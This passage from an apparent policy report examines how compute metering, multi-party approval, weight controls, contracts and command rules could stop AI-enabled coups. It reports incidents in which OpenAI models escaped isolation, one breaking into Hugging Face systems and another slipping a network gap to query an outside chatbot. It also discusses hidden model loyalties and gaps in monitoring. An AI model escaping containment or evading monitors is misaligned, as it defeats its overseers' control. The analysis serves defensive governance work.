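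Governments already require private companies to act on their behalf. Airlines check passengers' identities, banks report suspicious payments, and according to Heim and colleagues, some laws require compute providers to detect and report child sexual abuse material. The last comes closest to reading customers' content, but that material is illegal wherever it is found, whereas the legality of a request to summarise someone's messages depends on who makes it and why.

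Other governments may also refuse to let American companies report on them. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight could cost American providers foreign public-sector customers. France's AI Commission complained that the revoked order would strengthen American dominance by slowing other countries' AI development. An international regime might address that complaint, but the nuclear precedent is discouraging. Bernabei and colleagues count seven years from the first American proposal in 1946 to the speech that started serious talks, and another four before the International Atomic Energy Agency's statute came into force.

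### Approval in seconds, or in advance

A keyholder who takes two weeks to approve a 100-day training run delays one project. Nobody could approve individual chatbot requests at that pace. If a billion people each sent one request a day, about 11,600 would arrive every second, and each person would expect an answer almost immediately.

Software could sign the requests automatically, but then the keyholders would only be writing its rules. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe chips that could enforce such rules through an added secure processor. They concede that writing the rules may not be entirely feasible, because misuse often depends on what someone does with the results rather than on the computation.

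The practical alternative is to approve capacity in advance. Each organisation would receive an allowance for a set period, such as the next quarter. Ansari describes proposed chip designs that would reduce the remaining allowance with each authorised computation. An inspector could spend weeks reviewing an application without keeping users waiting.

An allowance can run out early if demand grows faster than expected. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If its compute use had grown at the same rate and keyholders had based its allowance on use at the start of the quarter, the allowance would have run out after about 59 days. Anthropic would then have had to get emergency approval or turn customers away for a month. A generous margin would prevent this, but a company that routinely had twice the allowance it needed could easily hide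 a 190-chip project in the surplus.

Capacity also changes hands. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The deal added no chips but changed which company would decide how to use them, so keyholders would need to review such deals as well as new buildings. The November export rule does this for a narrow purpose, by requiring a licence if an operator later switches a data centre to serving restricted customers above the threshold.

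As with training runs, the purpose of a deployment can change the day after the keyholders sign. But approval for a deployment comes up for renewal each quarter, so the keyholders could refuse to renew it if, for instance, a leader had suspended elections. Shorter approval periods strengthen this protection but create more paperwork for honest users.

A chip would slow down or stop when its licence expired. Sastry and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit a remote shut-off to disable computing infrastructure, causing heavy financial losses and sometimes putting lives at risk. If a hospital's systems depended on an AI service, a missed renewal could cause the same kind of harm without an attack.

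### A veto over services already in use

Refusing inference would be more intrusive than refusing a training run, because it would take away something people already use. Keyholders could also threaten to cut off a single newspaper, bank or political party. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that the digital economy makes up 10 per cent of American GDP, and argue that much of its growth came from people being free to compute without permission. Inference on AI chips is only part of that economy, but its share is growing.

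They think multi-party control could spread power by stopping lone actors from taking drastic steps, but could also "concentrate enormous power" in every party with a veto. They fear that companies might capture the regulator and that centralised control could help a government suppress dissent. This is a serious objection in a report about coups, because a leader who controlled one keyholder could switch off the opposition's AI while claiming to enforce a safety rule.

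The number of signatures required makes a large difference. Suppose there are five keyholders, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being under the plotter's control.

| Signatures needed to run a deployment | Chance the plotter can block an opponent | Chance the plotter can approve their own deployment |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any one | 0.001% | 41% |

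Requiring every signature is sensible for a rare and dangerous training run, where a wrongful refusal does relatively little harm. For inference, it would let a plotter who controls one keyholder block other people's deployments. A majority rule is much safer on both counts, but only if the keyholders are independent. A president who controls one national agency may well control the rest, so at least some keyholders would have to be courts, opposition appointees or foreign bodies.

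Aarne and Petrie propose several remedies for the danger of abuse, including that governments put the controls only on specialised AI chips and never on personal devices. Sastry and colleagues make a similar recommendation, and estimate that AI chips for data centres made up only about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. This limit is more reassuring about training than about inference, because hardly any citizen trains a frontier model, but hundreds of millions of people use chatbots that run on these chips. Leaving their phones alone would not put their AI use out of the keyholders' reach.

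Another remedy is to require several states to agree before anyone can change the rules on the chips. For operating licences, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of a group of major states could be enough, so all of them would have to agree to shut somebody off. This arrangement, shown in the bottom row of the table, protects an opposition party from its own government if a foreign state is willing to sign. It also lets a plotter who leads one of those states license their own deployment.

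Aarne and Petrie point out that multilateral consent also has a weakness. A state that secretly found a way around the controls could refuse to sign the update that would fix the flaw, and would then be the only state not bound by the rules.

They also propose that chips always allow a minimum amount of computing. A small cluster with slow links to the outside could run anything, and inference on a model that authorities had once judged safe could be permanently allowed. Both guarantees would help protect a newspaper or a small company from a hostile keyholder, but they could also protect repression. Message screening is easy to split among single servers, and the model that does it may pass any ordinary safety test. If the guaranteed minimum were large enough to be useful to citizens, a security service could probably run its screening on many such clusters, unless somebody counted them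 together.

Verification without a shut-off avoids the veto. The chips would let their owner prove certain facts to outsiders, and an owner who considered a demand illegal could refuse. Aarne and Petrie argue that this would add little to governments' power, because information technology already makes surveillance easy for a state that wants it. If a state refused, other states could retaliate. Within one country, a company that refused might face a court, but a government that refused would face only public suspicion. That suspicion might still be useful early in a crisis, when soldiers and officials are deciding whom to believe.

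Sastry and colleagues would restrict advance controls to harms too large to compensate for afterwards. A successful coup meets that condition, since the people liable for compensation would control the courts. Most misuse of inference does not meet it, and penalties after the fact would be less intrusive. Sastry and colleagues also recommend safeguards such as judicial review, independent inspectors inside the regulator, whistleblower protection, public reports and a review of the thresholds at least once a year. In a working democracy, these would make an abusive veto much harder to use. They would weaken as a leader replaced the judges and inspectors, so a metering system that was safe when a parliament approved it could become dangerous a few years later without any change to the hardware.

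## What other rules could reach the misuse of existing models?

Any inference cut-off that honest users could tolerate would also miss much of the misuse that a training gate misses. But people can refuse at other moments, such as when a company starts using a new model, a ministry buys access to it, or an army decides whose orders its machines follow. Rules that apply at these moments require little or no information about how much compute anyone uses. Their main weakness is that the person they are meant to restrain may be able to remove them.

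### A gate between research and internal use

OpenAI already reviews its models after training has begun. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, models run in isolated environments without internet access. In internal deployment, employees use a model for ordinary work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI moves a model to the next stage only after reviewing the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

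OpenAI tightened these rules after an incident in July. During a security test, one of its research models escaped its isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that now tracks every research inference job and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It works on the servers that run the models, so it doesn't depend on researchers building a stop function into their programs. If the system fails, the output stops too.

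The 35-second delay occurs because servers briefly reuse a recent permission check. So at least one company's chips already need continuing permission to run a model. Requiring a second signature from outside the company would probably take much less engineering work than designing new chips.

The 35 seconds are counted only from when somebody decides to stop the job. On 20 September a model in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that the job ran for about two and a half hours before staff stopped it.

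Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. In August 2026 OpenAI called the original framework, mostly written in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. One company therefore writes the rules, runs the review and can shut the model off. A chief executive who wanted private use of a new model would have to overrule the safety group and get past the board committee. That might deter an opportunist, but it would do little to stop someone who controlled the board.

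Before internal deployment, OpenAI tests whether the model evades restrictions and installs classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Monitors then look mainly for models that leak data. An executive who asked the model how to divide a parliament would probably not set off any of these checks.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They could raise an alarm, but OpenAI's leadership still decides whether to deploy a model.

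A law could require independent keyholders to sign off at this point, when they would have a model to test and not just a plan. The review could cover every new model that a large company wants its staff to use, however much compute it took to train, including the Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. It would mainly obstruct routes to power that depend on a private lead, such as a secret weapons programme, and would not affect models that employees already use.

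### Joint control over weights and unguarded models

An insider can do the most damage with a model that has no safeguards. Forethought recommends that companies avoid training such models where possible. Otherwise, staff should use them only through an interface that logs every request, or only with the permission of several people. These controls would have to apply to senior executives too.

Cryptography can enforce part of this. A company could encrypt the weights and split the key among five people so that any three could rebuild it, but any two would learn nothing about it. Like the lock on a nuclear weapon, this restricts use of the finished product. The protection is weaker once the chips have loaded the weights, because whoever controls the software on those chips can then use the model. The joint control therefore also has to cover the software.

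Forethought also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of each model straight after training and storing it in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short string computed from all the weights, and it changes if anyone alters even one of them, so it would reveal even the 50-hour fine-tuning job in the earlier example. Auditors would need to check the copy in use, and the fingerprint can't reveal a hidden loyalty that was in the model before the fingerprint was taken.

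Internal logs are harder to use well because a researcher who removes a model's refusals may be doing legitimate work to test its dangers. Forethought would allow such work by default, then have reviewers compare the logs with the person's official duties. Projects that use a lot of compute would need more people to sign off and a closer review. The company would also tell others, including legislators from all major parties, who uses its models, for what and with how much compute. Independent auditors would have deep enough access to check this information.

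The reviewers would have the same trouble as anyone else recognising political misuse from text. But they would know who made each request, and a finance director who asks for a hacking model without safeguards is easier to question than an anonymous customer. A company also has more right to read its employees' exchanges with its own models than a state has to read its citizens' messages.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but expects this to be harder if they barely reduce productivity and many people understand their purpose. An executive would have to dismiss the security team, end the audits or demand an exception, and any of these would alert someone. But if AI systems ran the company's security, one instruction might be enough to remove the safeguards, so Forethought wants different human teams to control different stages of development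 even after full automation becomes possible.

### Limits in government contracts

A company that sells AI to a government can restrict its use by contract. Forethought considers contracts a particularly promising way to spread power, because they are fairly easy to arrange and can give both sides a veto over dangerous projects. In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department tested this idea.

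Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the rest of the chronology from the court's opinion. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and gave the company three days to accept that term. Anthropic refused two days later.

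On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The restrictions also apply to defence contractors that use Claude for Pentagon work.

The department had relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them for violating the company's constitutional rights. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes Lin as writing that national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after applying the label, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

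On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on procurement security. The majority found ample support for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The exclusion stands until the full court agrees to do so. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that it probably would, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

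Anthropic's two prohibitions covered uses that a training gate barely restricts. The company kept them despite considerable harm to itself, but the department could replace it with a supplier that accepted "any lawful use". The appeals court's ruling may also discourage other companies from refusing. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain about their position.

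The department also has a reasonable argument. In a democracy, elected officials should decide how the army uses its equipment, and a company that can veto military operations also has a great deal of unaccountable power. That is a good reason for a legislature to write the two limits into law, so that they bind every supplier and ministry. A president could then escape them only by getting the law repealed or openly breaking it. A law would also cover a police force that runs an open-weight model on its own chips.

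### Who commands the machines

Robot soldiers that obey one person need very little compute to operate, so the rules that matter are about who commands them. Forethought proposes that no individual should control enough military AI to stage a coup, and gives two ways to arrange this. Each junior officer could command a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general could move a large force only through human subordinates. Or a large group of weapons could act together, but only on orders approved by several people. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

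Under the first arrangement, a plotter would still have to persuade many officers. But this arrangement is slower, and an army that fears a faster enemy will want to drop it. Joint approval has the same problem as the keyholders for inference, since one disloyal or frightened officer can paralyse the country's defence if every approver must agree.

Buying from several suppliers is meant to limit the harm from secret loyalties. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army's autonomous weapons could be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing. Five equal suppliers would each provide 20 per cent, and an army would need more than ten to keep every supplier below a tenth. No army is likely to find that many good suppliers, so with five, the other four suppliers' weapons would need standing instructions to resist a coup. Forethought adds that the suppliers must also use models from different AI developers,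 or one developer could compromise all of them. The Pentagon moved in the wrong direction when it excluded Anthropic, since only a handful of American companies make models of that quality.

Forethought also suggests a remote off switch, controlled by people, that works even if the weapon's AI doesn't. Whoever held the switch could use it to disable units defending the government, so several people would need to control it jointly.

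More speculatively, Forethought suggests forbidding autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave any human insurrection to human soldiers. That rule is simpler than a general duty to obey the law. But a plotter might not need the weapons to fire, because surrounding a parliament with them could be enough of a threat.

Legislatures and armed forces would enforce these rules. A head of state might block them before the army buys the weapons, but would find them harder to undo later if changes to the command software also needed several signatures. Timing matters more for these rules than for the others, because once the army has machines that obey one person, nobody may be able to force a change.

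### Triggers other than training compute

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model as carrying systemic risk based on criteria besides compute, including the number of registered end users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. Counting users is a good way to find a model that could skew the opinions of millions of people, but it can easily miss repression, because an interior ministry that screens 50 million citizens may be a single business user. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

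Ansari cites work by Pistillo showing that the Act applies, with only narrow exceptions, to systems that companies deploy internally, but adds that nobody has worked out what a company must do at the inference stage.

Another approach is to regulate the company as a whole, as California's SB 53 partly does. TensorFeed notes that the law puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the law applies only to companies that have trained a model above its compute threshold, so a rich developer could escape it by staying below that threshold. A rule based on revenue or total spending on AI would not have this gap. It could cover internal inference, fine-tuning and small experiments together, but not a government that runs its own system.

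Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how far they would regulate a company's own use of its models.

- Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. If approval is tied only to release, an executive could use an unreleased model in the meantime, or never release it.
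- Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its effect on internal use would depend on when the regulator chose to call a model dangerous.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which gives it the best chance of reaching internal use. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but a coup would be intended. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

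All three proposals would help more against a company's chief executive than against a president, because the Commerce Department answers to the president. A president could tell the regulator to ignore a friendly company and block the models of an unfriendly one. None of the proposals would override stronger state laws, so California could still enforce its own rules against a company that the federal government protected.

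### Where a modest meter would help

Most of these rules need no measurement of compute.

| Rule | Routes it mainly reaches | Who enforces it | How a determined leader could remove it | Compute metering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate before internal use | Secret build-out, hacking, economic dominance | The company; outside keyholders if a law required them | Overrule the safety group and the board, or capture the keyholders | Useful during testing |
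| Joint control of weights, with audited logs | Secret loyalties, misuse by company insiders | Security staff and outside auditors | Dismiss the staff and end the audits | Needed for each job |
| Limits in government contracts | Backsliding, weapons loyal to one person | The supplier and the courts | Change supplier or run an open-weight model | Useful |
| Distributed command and several suppliers | All the routes that use autonomous weapons already in service | The legislature and the armed forces | Block the rules before the army buys the weapons | None |
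| Number of users | Skewing mass opinion | The European Commission | Little need to, since repression may involve one user | None |
| Regulation of the whole company | Misuse inside large developers | A state or national regulator | Capture the regulator | Needed only to limit internal use |

Of these rules, logging internal use depends most on metering, because auditors can't review a job that nobody recorded. A 190-chip project would be far too small to show up as a gap between the logs and the company's total computing use. A better method is to have the servers block any job without a log entry. Control Room already ties research jobs to a central permission system, so a company could extend the same check to everything its staff run. Auditors would then receive the chip-hours, model and account for each job, and would ask for the text only when something looked odd.

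A meter could also stop a company from using a new model at scale before the review is over. Keyholders could allow a fixed amount of inference for testing, and the servers would stop when it ran out. Unlike a cooling-off period that bans only AI research, this limit would also cover hacking and political strategy.

Government contracts could set a token allowance suited to office work, which could be checked against the counts that suppliers already keep for billing. A ministry with 50,000 staff who each use 50,000 tokens a day would use 2.5 billion a day. Screening the messages of 50 million people took 250 billion a day, a hundred times as many, so the difference would be obvious without anyone reading a prompt. Agents would make the difference harder to see, because about 2,200 of them, each using as many tokens as those in the AISI test, would match the screening total.

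The count would have to go to someone outside the ministry and the supplier, such as a legislature's audit office, because both may want the contract to grow. It would not cover a ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own servers, though an audit office with the right to inspect public spending could still ask why the ministry bought the servers.
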